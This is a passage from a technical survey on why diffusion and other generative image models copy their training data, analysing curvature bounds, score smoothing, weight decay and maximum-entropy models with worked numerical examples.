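where $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ is the permitted error in the score and $\tau$ the permitted probability of failure. In their experiment, $d=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, which means a blur of 0.14. The factor $(2\delta)^{-(d+4)/2}$ is then 125,000. For the same blur in 100 dimensions, it is about $10^{88}$. A better proof could not lower this number much. By the volume argument of Biroli and colleagues, it takes about $10^{85}$ clouds of this width to fill the space that a standard Gaussian occupies in 100 dimensions.

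With that many training points, a fresh sample from the target would typically be as close to one of them as a generated sample is, so nobody could tell from a single sample whether it was a blurred training point or new data. In the two-dimensional plot by Li and colleagues, the samples cluster around the training points. These clusters are far from a smooth Gaussian cloud, so they can appear only when the training set is too small for the score to be accurate at the final noise level.

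Li and colleagues conclude that closeness to the target distribution is not a sufficient criterion for judging a generative model, and that theory needs a separate measure of creativity. Their example supports the narrower conclusion that samples can depend on the training set however accurate the score is. It does not show that a model with an accurate score copies more often than expected by chance. For images with thousands of pixels, no training set is large enough to make the empirical score accurate at low noise, so the regime they describe cannot be reached.

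### A conditionally strongly log-concave model that copies

Requiring conditional strong log-concavity of the model instead of the data does not help either, as a simple construction shows. Split each image once, into a coarse part $x$ that is a single number proportional to the average brightness, and a detail $\bar x$ that contains everything else. To generate an image, draw $x$ from any density fitted to the training values. Then find the training example $i(x)$ whose coarse part is nearest to $x$, and output its detail with a little Gaussian noise:

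$$p(\bar x\,|\,x)=\mathcal N\bigl(\bar x;\;\bar x_{i(x)},\;\varepsilon^2 I\bigr).$$

For every $x$ this is a Gaussian whose energy has curvature $1/\varepsilon^2$ in every direction. The model is therefore conditionally strongly log-concave with $\alpha=\beta=1/\varepsilon^2$ for all coarse parts. Its condition number is 1, the best possible, so a Langevin sampler needs few steps. Yet each sample is a training image with slightly different brightness and a little noise. With 128 × 128 independent pixels of variance 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a sample is typically at a distance of about 1.3 from its original, while two unrelated images are about 181 apart.

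Adding more levels would not prevent this. Once the first details identify a training example, every later factor can use the next detail of the same example. The definition allows such a model because it restricts the shape of each conditional density but not how its centre depends on the coarse part. In this model, a tiny change in brightness can move the centre from one training image to another. Every conditional density would still be Gaussian if these jumps were smoothed.

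Score matching even favours this model. The training loss of Guth and colleagues is the average of $\tfrac12\|\nabla_{\bar x} E\|^2-\Delta_{\bar x} E$ over the training examples. For the copying model, the gradient is zero at every training example and the sum of second derivatives is $\bar d/\varepsilon^2$, where $\bar d$ is the number of detail coefficients. The loss is therefore $-\bar d/\varepsilon^2$, which falls without limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. If the data are standard Gaussian, the true density has a loss of about $-\bar d/2$. Minimising this loss over all conditionally strongly log-concave models would therefore produce a model that copies.

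Diffusion models are a second example. They also fit the framework of Guth and colleagues if the noisy intermediate versions of a sample count as extra variables. When the sampler uses the empirical score, each small step adds Gaussian noise to a fixed point, so the step's distribution is strongly log-concave, but the steps together lead to a training example.

Only the upper curvature bound $\beta$ guarantees that the details vary, because it keeps the variance in every direction at or above $1/\beta$, by the Cramér–Rao inequality. The lower bound $\alpha$, which makes a density strongly log-concave, keeps that variance at or below $1/\alpha$, by the Brascamp–Lieb inequality. Raising $\alpha$ therefore lowers the limit on how much the details can vary.

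### What an upper curvature bound excludes

Suppose the curvature of the energy never exceeds $\beta$ in any direction. It may be negative, so the density can have many peaks. At any point $a$, let $g$ be the gradient of the energy. A displacement $u$ then raises the energy by at most $g\cdot u+\beta\|u\|^2/2$, so

$$p(a+u)\;\ge\;p(a)\,e^{-g\cdot u-\beta\|u\|^2/2}.$$

Integrating over $u$ gives 1 on the left and at least $p(a)\,(2\pi/\beta)^{d/2}$ on the right, whatever $g$ is. The density is therefore at most $(\beta/2\pi)^{d/2}$ everywhere. Multiplying by the volume of a ball of radius $r$ and by the number of training examples shows that a sample lands within $r$ of any of them with probability at most

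$$n\,\frac{(\beta r^2/2)^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}.$$

A sharper bound also holds. The density equals a Gaussian centred at $a$ with variance $1/\beta$, multiplied by a factor whose logarithm is convex. The factor is therefore convex too, so its average over a sphere centred at $a$ never falls as the radius grows. This means the density has no more probability within any distance $r$ of $a$ than the Gaussian does. The chance of landing within $r$ of at least one of the $n$ examples is then at most $n\,P(\chi^2_d\le\beta r^2)$, where $\chi^2_d$ is the sum of the squares of $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables.

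Both bounds are easy to evaluate for $n=10{,}000$, $d=100$ and $r=3$. For comparison, two points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 apart.

| Upper curvature bound β | Bound from the volume | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-28}$ | $2\times10^{-30}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ |
| 5 | uninformative | 0.004 |
| 100 | uninformative | uninformative |

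A better proof could not improve the result in the last row, because there is a counterexample. Consider a mixture with a Gaussian of variance 0.01 centered on every training point. Its curvature never exceeds 100, and its samples are typically at a distance of 1 from a training point, well inside the radius of 3.

In high dimensions, the sharper bound means that a model cannot reproduce a training example much more precisely than $1/\sqrt\beta$ per coordinate, almost regardless of the number of training examples. For 16,384 pixels of variance 1 and $\beta=100$, this excludes copies with an error of 0.05 per pixel but not those with an error of 0.1, which anyone would still recognise as copies. To exclude recognisable copies, $\beta$ has to be close to one over the variance of the data.

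For whole images this is impossible, because $\beta$ must be at least one over the variance in the least variable direction. If some fine coefficients of the target have a standard deviation of 0.01, an accurate model needs $\beta\ge10{,}000$, even if the broad structures vary a hundred times as much. Splitting an image into layers helps because each layer can have its own upper bound, scaled to its own variance.

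The argument carries over to a conditional factor. If a generated image is within $r$ of a training image, its finest detail is also within $r$ of that image's finest detail, because an orthogonal projection never increases distances. For each fixed coarse part, the sharper bound applies to the detail alone. Averaging over coarse parts leaves the bound unchanged, so

$$\text{copy rate}\;\le\; n\,P\bigl(\chi^2_{\bar d}\le\beta r^2\bigr),$$

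with the upper curvature bound and number of coefficients of the finest detail. The coarse part can have any distribution.

This also means that the model could copy the coarse part exactly and add new texture, as in the repeated layouts that Majhi and Bagchi found in Stable Diffusion. Ruling that out requires applying the bound to the coarser details, which have fewer coefficients. Suppose all coefficients have variance 1, $\beta=1$, there are 10,000 training images, and a match means an error of at most 0.3 per coefficient. For the 48 coefficients that refine an image from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 pixels, the bound is $2\times10^{-13}$. For the 12 coefficients that refine it from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4, the bound rises to 0.2, though a match among so few numbers means little.

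The quartic φ⁴ energy has no finite $\beta$, so the bound does not apply directly. But the density near a training field depends only on the energy nearby. If every pixel of the training field lies between −2 and 2, the curvature at the critical point stays below 76 while all pixels stay between −2.5 and 2.5. Repeating the calculation within this range shows that a fresh φ⁴ field matches all 16,384 pixels of a given training field to within 0.1 with probability below $10^{-2500}$. Guth and colleagues build the potential in their fitted energies from bumps that vanish outside a limited range of pixel values, so these energies do have a finite $\beta$. Its size depends on the fitted weights.

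### What a small error excludes

An accurate model cannot copy much more often than chance, whether or not it is log-concave. The probabilities of landing within $r$ of a training example under the model and under the target differ by at most the total variation, so

$$\text{copy rate}\;\le\;\text{rate for fresh data}\;+\;\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,p).$$

Guth and colleagues bound the total variation by adding up the errors of all factors. Their theorems could therefore guarantee against copying, but only if this sum is small enough at 16,384 pixels. Even with perfect sampling, the bound guarantees that at most 1% is added to the copy rate only if the factors' learning errors total no more than 0.0002 in KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 2, the bound reaches 1 and can't rule out any amount of copying.

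For Gaussian coefficients, a 1.1% error in all 16,384 standard deviations gives a KL divergence of 2. To keep the divergence below 0.0002, the model would have to keep each error below about 0.011%.

In the favourable case where the family contains the target and the fit is as efficient as maximum likelihood, the learning error, measured by expected KL divergence, is about $m/2n$ for $m$ parameters and a large number $n$ of training samples. In the table, $n$ is 10,000 for φ⁴ and 4,000 for lensing. The figure of 300 weights is the approximate total in a similar model by Lempereur and Mallat. The figure of 8,400 is the number that seven octaves would allow, with twelve sub-bands per octave and 100 coupling weights per sub-band.

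| Weights in total | Bound on total variation, φ⁴ | Bound on total variation, lensing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 8,400 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Even with perfect sampling and a correct family, the bound would only limit the copying rate to between 9 and 72 percentage points above the rate for fresh data. There is no reason to think the family is correct for the lensing maps. Guth and colleagues could not evaluate the KL errors from sampling, so they have no value for the total.

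Total variation is a poor measure of novelty in high dimensions. It is 0.68 between the two Gaussians whose standard deviations differ by 1.1%, even though neither copies anything and nobody could tell their samples apart by eye.

The Wasserstein distance is more forgiving. Pair each generated sample with a sample from the target. If the generated sample is within $r$ of a training example, its partner is within $r+s$ of the same example, unless the two partners are more than $s$ apart. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most $W_2^2/s^2$, so

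$$\text{copy rate}\;\le\;\text{rate for fresh data at distance }r+s\;+\;\frac{W_2^2}{s^2}.$$

For the same two Gaussians, $W_2$ is 1.4. With $r=18$ and $s=64$, the last term is 0.05%, and the rate for fresh data is negligible because unrelated samples are 181 apart. The convergence theorems of Gao and colleagues would therefore rule out most copying if a developer could meet their assumption about the score.

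Log-concavity helps here if the whole model is strongly log-concave, because Talagrand's inequality then gives $W_2^2\le 2\,\mathrm{KL}/\alpha$. A KL divergence of 10 leaves the total variation bound uninformative, but with $\alpha=1$ and $s=64$ it limits the last term to 0.5%. This bound does not extend directly to a conditionally log-concave model, where Talagrand's inequality only compares details that have the same coarse part. A small error in the coarse part could still change the details completely, as it does in the copying model. To extend the bound, Guth and colleagues would need a further condition on how smoothly the details depend on the coarse part.

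### The claim read as a statement about the whole method

The claim is stronger if it covers everything Guth and colleagues did, including their choice of a small exponential family. They argue that, because their lensing model is a maximum-entropy model, the most spread-out density with given averages of its statistics, it does not lack diversity. This argument depends on having few statistics. The training set always matches its own averages, and with a long enough list of statistics, nothing else would match them.

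A rough calculation shows how strongly having few parameters protects against copying. It compares two models with $m$ parameters, one trained on all $n$ examples and the other on all except $x_i$. The second model can generate a sample close to $x_i$ only by chance. In maximum-likelihood fitting with many examples, including $x_i$ raises the log-density at $x_i$ by about $m/n$ on average. Akaike's information criterion, a standard way to compare models of different sizes, corrects for the same effect. The model's density at a typical training example is therefore about $e^{m/n}$ times what it would have been without that example.

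With 700 weights, this factor is 1.07 for φ⁴ and 1.19 for lensing. With 8,400 weights, it is 2.3 and about 8, respectively. Even a factor of 8 is harmless, because chance matches are so rare. In a standard Gaussian with 16,384 dimensions, the probability that a fresh sample matches a given point to within 0.5 per coordinate is about $e^{-9900}$. Offsetting that would require $m/n$ in the thousands, or tens of millions of weights for 10,000 fields. The copying model has about as many parameters as the training set has pixel values (164 million), since it stores every training image.

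By the same estimate, giving up translation symmetry would not by itself lead to copying. Using separate weights for each of the 1,024 positions in a sub-band would increase the number of weights from 700 to about 717,000. This would raise $m/n$ to 72 for the φ⁴ data, far below the thousands needed for copying.

The estimate is an average, and a very unusual example can raise its own density by much more. The estimate also assumes maximum likelihood, whereas Guth and colleagues use score matching. Log-concavity matters for this substitution because Koehler and colleagues showed that score matching can be exponentially less accurate than maximum likelihood when a distribution's peaks are far apart. Log-concavity also helps the sampler reach the fitted density in a practical number of steps. A slower sampler would produce worse fields but not copies, because it starts from white noise and the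 fitted energy has no valleys around individual training fields.

The claim is therefore plausible for the φ⁴ and lensing models, mainly because they have so few weights. Log-concavity lets a developer fit such a small model reliably and sample from it quickly. For photographs, a developer would probably replace the short list of statistics with a large neural network. That model could have enough parameters to store its training set, even if every factor were still strongly log-concave.

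## Smooth data and smooth learned scores

A large neural network isn't restricted to a short list of statistics that would keep it from storing its training set, so the usual assumption is instead that the target density is smooth. An upper bound on the learned model's curvature limits how precisely it can copy training data. Smooth data would therefore help if the learned model were also smooth, but the training loss works against this.

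### The true score has the higher training loss

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, study densities of the form

$$p(x)=e^{-C\|x\|^2/2}\,f(x),$$

where $f$ lies between two positive constants and has $k$ bounded derivatives. The tails are like a Gaussian's, but there can be many peaks.

Denoising score matching is a regression, so the loss of any candidate score exceeds the minimum by its mean squared distance from the minimiser, averaged over noisy training examples. For the true score, this excess is

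$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p_t}\bigl\|\nabla\log\hat p_t(x)-\nabla\log p_t(x)\bigr\|^2=\mathrm{FI}(\hat p_t\,\|\,p_t),$$

the Fisher divergence between the noised training set and the noised target. It is positive for every finite training set drawn from a density, however smooth.

Ye and colleagues also prove that, for mixtures of well-separated components with equal weights, the gap at low noise is at least of order $d/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds even if the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension, as long as the growth rate stays below some limit.

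A single Gaussian shows where the $d/\sigma^2$ comes from. In the earlier example with 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the two scores differ by about 21 at $t=0.1$, so the gap is about 450. The empirical score's loss is almost zero there because it attributes the whole displacement from the nearest training example to noise, which is correct for a noisy training example. The true score accounts for almost none of the noise, because a smooth density is nearly flat over a distance $\sigma$ and carries little information about the noise's direction. A smoother density would be even flatter, so more smoothness does not close the gap.

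### Where the empirical score is rough

The two scores also differ in how fast they change from point to point. Take two training examples a distance $D$ apart and add noise without shrinking them. Along the line between them, the empirical score is $(\bar x(x)-x)/\sigma^2$, where $\bar x$ is the weighted average of the two examples. Differentiating the weights gives $\bar x'(x)=V(x)/\sigma^2$, where $V$ is the variance of the two positions under those weights. The slope of the score is therefore

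$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{V(x)}{\sigma^4}.$$

Halfway between the examples, both weights are ½ and $V=D^2/4$, so the slope is $D^2/4\sigma^4-1/\sigma^2$. Two points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions are about 14 apart. At $\sigma=0.1$, the slope halfway between them is about 500,000, while the true score's slope is never steeper than −1. For $n$ well-separated examples, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, with $D^2$ replaced by the smallest squared distance between examples and 4 replaced by 16.

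But noisy training examples hardly ever land near the midpoint. At $\sigma=0.1$ in 100 dimensions, a noisy example is about 1 away from its original, and the midpoint is 7 away. A network can therefore get the score at the midpoint completely wrong with almost no increase in training loss. To keep the loss low, it must still learn the pull near each example that Favero and colleagues analysed. The slope of that pull is $-1/\sigma^2$, or −100 at this noise level, which is still far steeper than the true score.

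Smooth data do not always have a smooth score once noise is added. Mooney, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Global Well-Posedness and Convergence Analysis of Score-Based Generative Models* that log-concavity keeps the score smooth. If the curvature of the energy starts between 0 and $\beta$, it stays between 0 and $(1-\sigma^2)\beta+\sigma^2$ after noising. They also construct a density that is not log-concave, whose energy has curvature between −1 and 3 at the start but no finite bound on its curvature by the time the noise variance reaches ½. The curvature is still finite at each point, but it grows without limit in magnitude far from the centre.

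When data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, the true score is also steep. Mooney and colleagues find that its slope typically grows like $1/\sigma^2$ as the noise level $\sigma$ falls, except in a small set of places where it can grow like $1/\sigma^4$. The part of the score that keeps samples on the surface is then as steep as the part that makes a model copy its training data, so limiting steepness in all directions would weaken both.

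### Smoothness in high dimension

Ye and colleagues also compare how large a network must be to represent each score. Up to logarithmic factors, the empirical score needs on the order of $n$ parameters, and the true score needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-d/2k}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the permitted error. The second number does not depend on $n$, so with enough data the true score needs fewer parameters.

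The theorem shows that networks of these sizes are sufficient, but it does not show that smaller ones would fail. For the empirical score, a storage argument gives a lower bound on size. A network that returns $n$ unrelated images must store them in its weights, so at fixed numerical precision the number of weights must grow in proportion to $n$.

The comparison favours the true score only if the training set is enormous or the density is extremely smooth. With $d=100$, $k=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound for the true score is $10^{50}$ parameters. A Gaussian's score needs at most about $d^2$ parameters because it is linear, and smoothness alone would not reduce the number that much.

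Convergence rates have the same weakness. Over all densities with $k$ bounded derivatives, the best total variation error that any method can guarantee from $n$ examples shrinks like $n^{-k/(2k+d)}$. This table leaves out constants and takes $k=2$:

| Dimension | Rate at 50,000 examples | Factor by which the data must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 4,096 |
| 100 | 0.81 | $5\times10^{15}$ |
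| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.99 | $10^{463}$ |

An accurate model cannot copy much more often than chance, but an error bound close to 1 does not rule out frequent copying. If the data lie on a surface, its dimension can replace $d$ in rates of this kind. This helps a great deal, although even a 20-dimensional surface requires many examples. Ye and colleagues note the same problem for their loss gap, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, but only at a rate of $n^{-1/d}$. In 100 dimensions, halving the gap would take about $10^{30}$ times as many examples.

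### Weight decay and pruning

Even if smooth data do not prevent copying, a developer can restrict the network so that it cannot represent the rough solution. Weight decay penalizes large weights. Since the weights of successive layers multiply, smaller weights limit how steep the learned score can be. A large learning rate has a similar effect, as *Taking a Big Step* showed in one dimension.

Ye and colleagues tested weight decay on mixtures of eight Gaussians, counting copies by the one-third rule. With 3,200 training points, wide networks with light decay copied heavily and assigned low likelihood to data from the target distribution. A suitable amount of decay reduced the copying and raised the likelihood. With 10,000 points, there was less copying, and strong decay made the model worse. They did not test weight decay on images, where the true score may be steep.

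On images, they tested pruning instead. They trained a diffusion transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, ranked its attention heads by their contribution at low noise, removed the least important 20%, and continued training. For comparison, they also tried removing 20% at random. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Copies among generated images | FID (lower is better) | Recall, a measure of diversity |
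|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 15.5 | 0.08 |
| Least important heads removed | 68.6% | 15.1 | 0.12 |
| Random heads removed | 66.9% | 17.1 | 0.09 |

The effect on copying is small, and more than two thirds of the images are still copies. Choosing heads by their role at low noise mainly preserved image quality and did not specifically target copying, since random pruning reduced copying slightly more. Precision, the share of generated images that look realistic by a standard metric, fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the chosen heads removed, but copies inflate that metric. Even without a fifth of its attention heads, the network evidently had enough capacity to copy.

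### A smoothed score between two training points

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works out exactly what a smoother score does to the samples. The training points are again −1 and +1. At low noise the empirical score is close to $(1-x)/\sigma^2$ for positive $x$ and $-(1+x)/\sigma^2$ for negative $x$, with a sudden jump at zero. Chen keeps this score outside the two training points and within a distance $\delta=\kappa\sigma$ of them, and joins the two pieces with a straight line:

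$$s(x)=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\qquad\text{for } |x|<1-\delta .$$

Small two-layer networks trained with weight decay learned almost exactly this shape, and stronger decay gave a smaller $\delta$. Chen proves that this function has nearly the smallest possible total change in slope among all functions with a sufficiently small training loss. Its training loss is low because noisy training points rarely fall in the middle section.

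The deterministic sampler then has an explicit solution. If a path is at a point $x$ in the middle section when the smoothed score takes over, at noise level $\sigma_0$, it moves outwards in a straight line and ends at $x/(1-\kappa\sigma_0)$, a new point between −1 and +1. Every other path ends exactly at a training point.

Chen's formulas let us calculate the share of samples that are new. The paths start out distributed like the noised training set, so a path reaches the middle section only if its noise points inwards and exceeds $\kappa$ standard deviations. The share of new samples is therefore at most 16% for $\kappa=1$ and 2.3% for $\kappa=2$. The proof requires a training loss that corresponds to $\kappa$ of at least about 1.9, which leaves at most 3% new. Even as $\kappa$ approaches zero, half the samples are copies, because the score on the outer side of each point has not changed.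 With a longer row of points, most would have neighbours on both sides, and more of the samples could be new. But a low training loss would still conflict with producing new samples, because it forces the score to be accurate at the noisy examples, where the accurate score points back to the training points.

When the training points lie on a line in higher dimensions, the samples spread along that line, while the noise perpendicular to it still vanishes. Stopping the sampler early with the empirical score cannot do this, since it leaves noise in every direction. Chen also trained networks without weight decay on points spaced evenly around a circle. The samples lay on nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon. On a circle of radius 1, the middle of each side is 0.02 from the circle with 16 points, but 0.29 away with four, where there are no real data.

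### Learning the shape of each peak

Other methods build the smoothing into the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein proximal operators describe score-based generative models and resolve memorization*, place a Gaussian on each of $N$ training examples and use a neural network to set its width in every direction. To derive the model, they interpret a diffusion model as one step of an optimisation over distributions, which trades likelihood against the distance that probability must move. The result is a Gaussian mixture with an explicit score at every noise level, since adding noise only widens the Gaussians. Generating a sample requires no reverse process, only picking a training example at random and drawing from its Gaussian.

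Stopping a sampler early with the empirical score amounts to using round Gaussians of equal width. On two-dimensional shapes such as a pair of thin crescents, Zhang and colleagues found that this gave either patchy or blurred samples, while the Gaussians in their own model stretched along the crescents and stayed thin across them. Their model used 5,000 centres and 50,000 training points. Its samples looked nearly right after 50,000 training steps, whereas an ordinary diffusion network took about a million steps and still did poorly on the crescents.

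Zhang and colleagues did not measure a copying rate, and their largest test had six dimensions. The training objective does not prevent copying either. It is score matching without added noise, so its loss falls without limit as a Gaussian centred on a training example narrows, as it did for the conditionally strongly log-concave model that copies. Only the smoothness of the network that sets the widths, or the end of training, limits this narrowing. For CIFAR-10 images, each centre would also need a matrix with 4.7 million distinct entries, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale in this form.

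### Raising the temperature

Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, change the weights in the empirical score and train a network on the result. In the simpler of their changes, they train the network without giving it the noise level as an input. Each training example then counts at whatever noise level best fits its distance from the current point, and its weight becomes proportional to that distance raised to the power $-(d-2)$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. For CIFAR-10, an example twice as far away as another has only $2^{-3070}$ times the nearer one's weight, so the sampler still collapses onto one example, though later.

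Their second change divides the exponent by a temperature $T$, which increases as the noise falls. At $T=700$, the example twice as far away has about 1/21 of the weight. The score then points towards an average of several training images. To limit computation, they average over only the $K$ nearest images, which they find by comparing either pixels or the features of an image-recognition network.

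Zhou and colleagues report these FID values against training images:

| Training target | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| No noise level | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| $T=5/\sigma$, 30 neighbours by pixels | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| $T=5/\sigma$, 30 neighbours by features | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| $T=5/\sigma$, 100 neighbours by pixels | 13.3 | 36.6 |
| $T=5/\sigma$, 100 neighbours by features | 8.4 | 9.5 |

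With $T=7/\sigma$ and 100 neighbours chosen by pixel similarity, the FID on CIFAR-10 rises to 50.8. Choosing the neighbours by feature similarity brings it back down to 8.0, presumably because images with similar features make better averages.

The gain in novelty is harder to judge, because Zhou and colleagues do not report a copying rate. They measure how far apart one sampling step pushes two nearby points that lie between two training images. At low noise, the empirical score pushes them strongly apart, while the smoothed scores and trained networks have a much weaker effect. This measures the roughness of the score, and Chen's two-point example shows that a smoother score need not produce fewer copies.

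More direct evidence comes from models trained on 1,000 photographs of cats and 200 of caracals, which are wild cats with long ears. An ordinary model copied its training images, while the smoothed one produced, for example, a grey animal with a caracal's face and short ears. No such animal exists in either group, so the picture is a success if the aim is novelty but not if the aim is fidelity.

### Samples where there are no data

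Averaging two portraits usually gives a double exposure, which isn't a plausible photograph however smooth the score is. In high dimension, averaging samples from a log-concave target can also give unrepresentative data, even though the density at the midpoint of two points is never below the smaller of their densities. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, samples are typically about 10 from the centre, while the midpoint of two samples is about 7 from it. Fewer than one fresh sample in 100,000 comes that close to the centre, even though the density there is higher. A generator of midpoints would produce data with half the correct variance.

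Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, reply that smoothing a score does much less damage than smoothing a density. If the smoothing is the same everywhere, averaging the score over nearby points is equivalent to averaging the log-density. Away from the data, the log-density is very large and negative, and it remains so after averaging.

For data on a flat surface, the argument is exact. Let $y$ be the distance from the surface. The log-density of the noised training set is a term that depends only on the position along the surface, minus $y^2/2\sigma^2$. Averaging the second term over random shifts of variance $w^2$ gives $-(y^2+w^2)/2\sigma^2$, which differs only by a constant. Smoothing the score therefore leaves the pull towards the surface unchanged, but blurs together the pulls towards individual training examples along it. With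 $\sigma=0.1$ and $w=0.5$, samples have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the surface if the score is smoothed, compared with 0.51 if the density is smoothed.

On a curved surface this is only approximately true. For a densely sampled circle of radius 1, a short calculation shows that smoothing with a small width $w$ moves the ring of samples inwards by about $w^2/2$. Farghly and colleagues prove a general bound. With enough data, the smoothed model differs from one smoothed only along the surface by an amount of order

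$$\frac{K}{\tau}\,(p+1),$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $p$ is the dimension of the surface, $K$ is the typical change in distance from the surface that the smoothing causes, and $\tau$ is the reach, which for a sphere equals its radius. The number of pixels does not appear directly, but it enters through $K$, which for smoothing of width $w$ in every direction is about $w\sqrt{d-p}$.

The theorem also requires the largest such change to be below $\tau/96$. For a 20-dimensional surface in the space of CIFAR-10 images, $w$ would have to be below about 1/5,300 of the reach. So little smoothing may not bridge the gaps between training examples. Farghly and colleagues prove that the smoothed model's samples stay near the surface and spread along it, but not that the model approaches the target distribution.

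Their experiments support the reply but also show its limits. They compressed 100 handwritten fours from the MNIST collection to 32 numbers each and smoothed the empirical score in that space. This produced new fours, whereas smoothing the density enough to get equally novel samples made the digits unrecognisable. In pixel space, they used closed loops of images with 10 or 16 training examples on each. Smoothing the score equally in all directions moved samples off the loop almost as fast as smoothing the density did, and on MNIST strong smoothing blurred the digits and sharply raised the FID. Smoothing only along the loop kept samples much closer to it, except where the loop was very curved.

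Farghly and colleagues had to know where the loop was to smooth along it. A developer does not know the corresponding surface for photographs, and many surfaces fit the same few examples. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the training points lay on a wavy circle. Light smoothing reproduced the waves, stronger smoothing gave a plain circle, and still stronger smoothing collapsed the samples to the centre. The kind of smoothing therefore partly determines which data the model is likely to generate. If trained networks smooth in the right directions, that tendency has to come from their architecture or training, which Farghly and colleagues leave for future work. Baptista and colleagues observe that developers have so far not adopted the proposed remedies for copying.

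## Generating from a fixed list of statistics

A developer who does not know in which directions to smooth a score can instead choose in advance which properties of the data the model should reproduce. Guth and colleagues chose a short list of statistics for each level of detail, and they needed log-concavity to fit and sample the resulting densities. Maximum-entropy generation also uses a short list of statistics but does not require log-concavity.

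### The most spread-out distribution with given averages

The developer chooses $r$ statistics $\phi(x)=(\phi_1(x),\dots,\phi_r(x))$ and estimates their averages $m$ from the training examples. Infinitely many distributions have these averages. The maximum-entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, selects the most spread-out one. If it exists, its density is

$$p_*(x)=\frac1Z\,e^{-\theta_*^{\mathsf T}\phi(x)},$$

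with weights $\theta_*$ that give the statistics the required averages. This is an exponential family, like the factors in Guth and colleagues' models, but its energy can have any number of valleys.

The training data affect $p_*$ only through the $r$ averages, so two training sets with the same averages give the same model, even if they share no examples. The model can return a particular training example only if the averages are detailed enough to identify it, which is unlikely when $r$ is small compared with the size of the data.

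With the training points −1 and +1, two statistics are enough to remove this protection. The average of $x^2$ is 1, and if that is the only statistic, the maximum-entropy distribution is a standard Gaussian. If the developer adds $x^4$, whose average is also 1, then $x^2$ must have zero variance, so the only possible values of $x$ are −1 and +1. No density has these averages, and any method that matches them exactly can generate only the training points.

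The same can happen with images. Suppose the statistics are all products of two pixel values in a 128 × 128 image, about 134 million of them, and the averages come from a single training image. Every sample from a distribution that matches these averages is that image multiplied by a random number. Averaging each product over all positions leaves only about 8,200 numbers. The maximum-entropy distribution is then a Gaussian field with the power spectrum of the training image, and its samples are new images. This averaging makes sense only for data with translation symmetry.

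### How long the list should be

For any weights $\theta$, the error of the model splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_*)+\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The first part comes from structure that the statistics miss. It does not depend on the amount of data, and a longer list can only reduce it. The second comes from estimating the averages with $n$ examples, and it grows roughly like $r/n$. *Scattering Spectra Models for Physics* (Cheng, Morel and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trade-off and adds that $r$ generally has to be small compared with the number of pixels when the averages come from a single field.

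The earlier estimate for exponential families implies that fitting $r$ statistics to $n$ training examples raises the density at each example by a factor of about $e^{r/n}$. For a field of 16,384 pixels, this increase is harmless until $r/n$ reaches the thousands. With 2,392 statistics, $r/n$ is in that range for one training field but only about 24 for 100 fields. The estimate assumes many examples, so it is a rough guide at best for a single field.

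*Minimax entropy* (2025) describes how to keep the list short by adding whichever statistic most reduces the model's entropy. Six filters chosen this way reproduced the texture in a picture of fur.

In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) learn the statistics instead. They trained two networks on a million texture patches. One computes 512 statistics of a noisy patch, the other computes their weights from the clean patch, and the model uses the gradient of the weighted sum to remove the noise. Generated textures looked at least as good as those from an earlier model with 176,640 statistics, more than the 49,152 numbers in a colour image of this size. Doubling the number of learned statistics to 1,024 brought no noticeable improvement.

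Learning the statistics weakens the counting argument for the training patches, because the networks were trained on those patches too. The argument still holds for a new texture if the generator only matches that texture's 512 statistics.

### Wavelet scattering statistics

For physical fields and time series, researchers often use wavelet scattering statistics, which start from a wavelet transform that separates directions as well as scales. Products of coefficients from two different bands average to about zero because the bands' frequencies barely overlap, so these averages carry no information about how the scales are related. The absolute values of the coefficients in one band vary slowly and show where that band is strong. They can correlate with coarser bands, as happens around filaments.

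The list contains the average absolute value and average square in each band, and the correlations of each map with the coarser bands and with maps from other bands. For $d$ pixels, the list has on the order of $(\log d)^3$ entries. Third and fourth powers of the data would capture similar information, but they amplify rare outliers.

Cheng and colleagues tested these statistics on five kinds of simulated field with 256 × 256 pixels, using 100 training fields for four kinds and 20 for the fifth. They transformed the full list of 11,705 statistics so that most entries were close to zero, then kept only those that stood out from their random variation. This left between 204 and 615 statistics, depending on the kind of field, and samples generated from the shorter list looked the same as those from the full list. In general, both lists also reproduced the histograms, the power spectra and coarse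 versions of the third- and fourth-order spectra.

### Matching each sample separately

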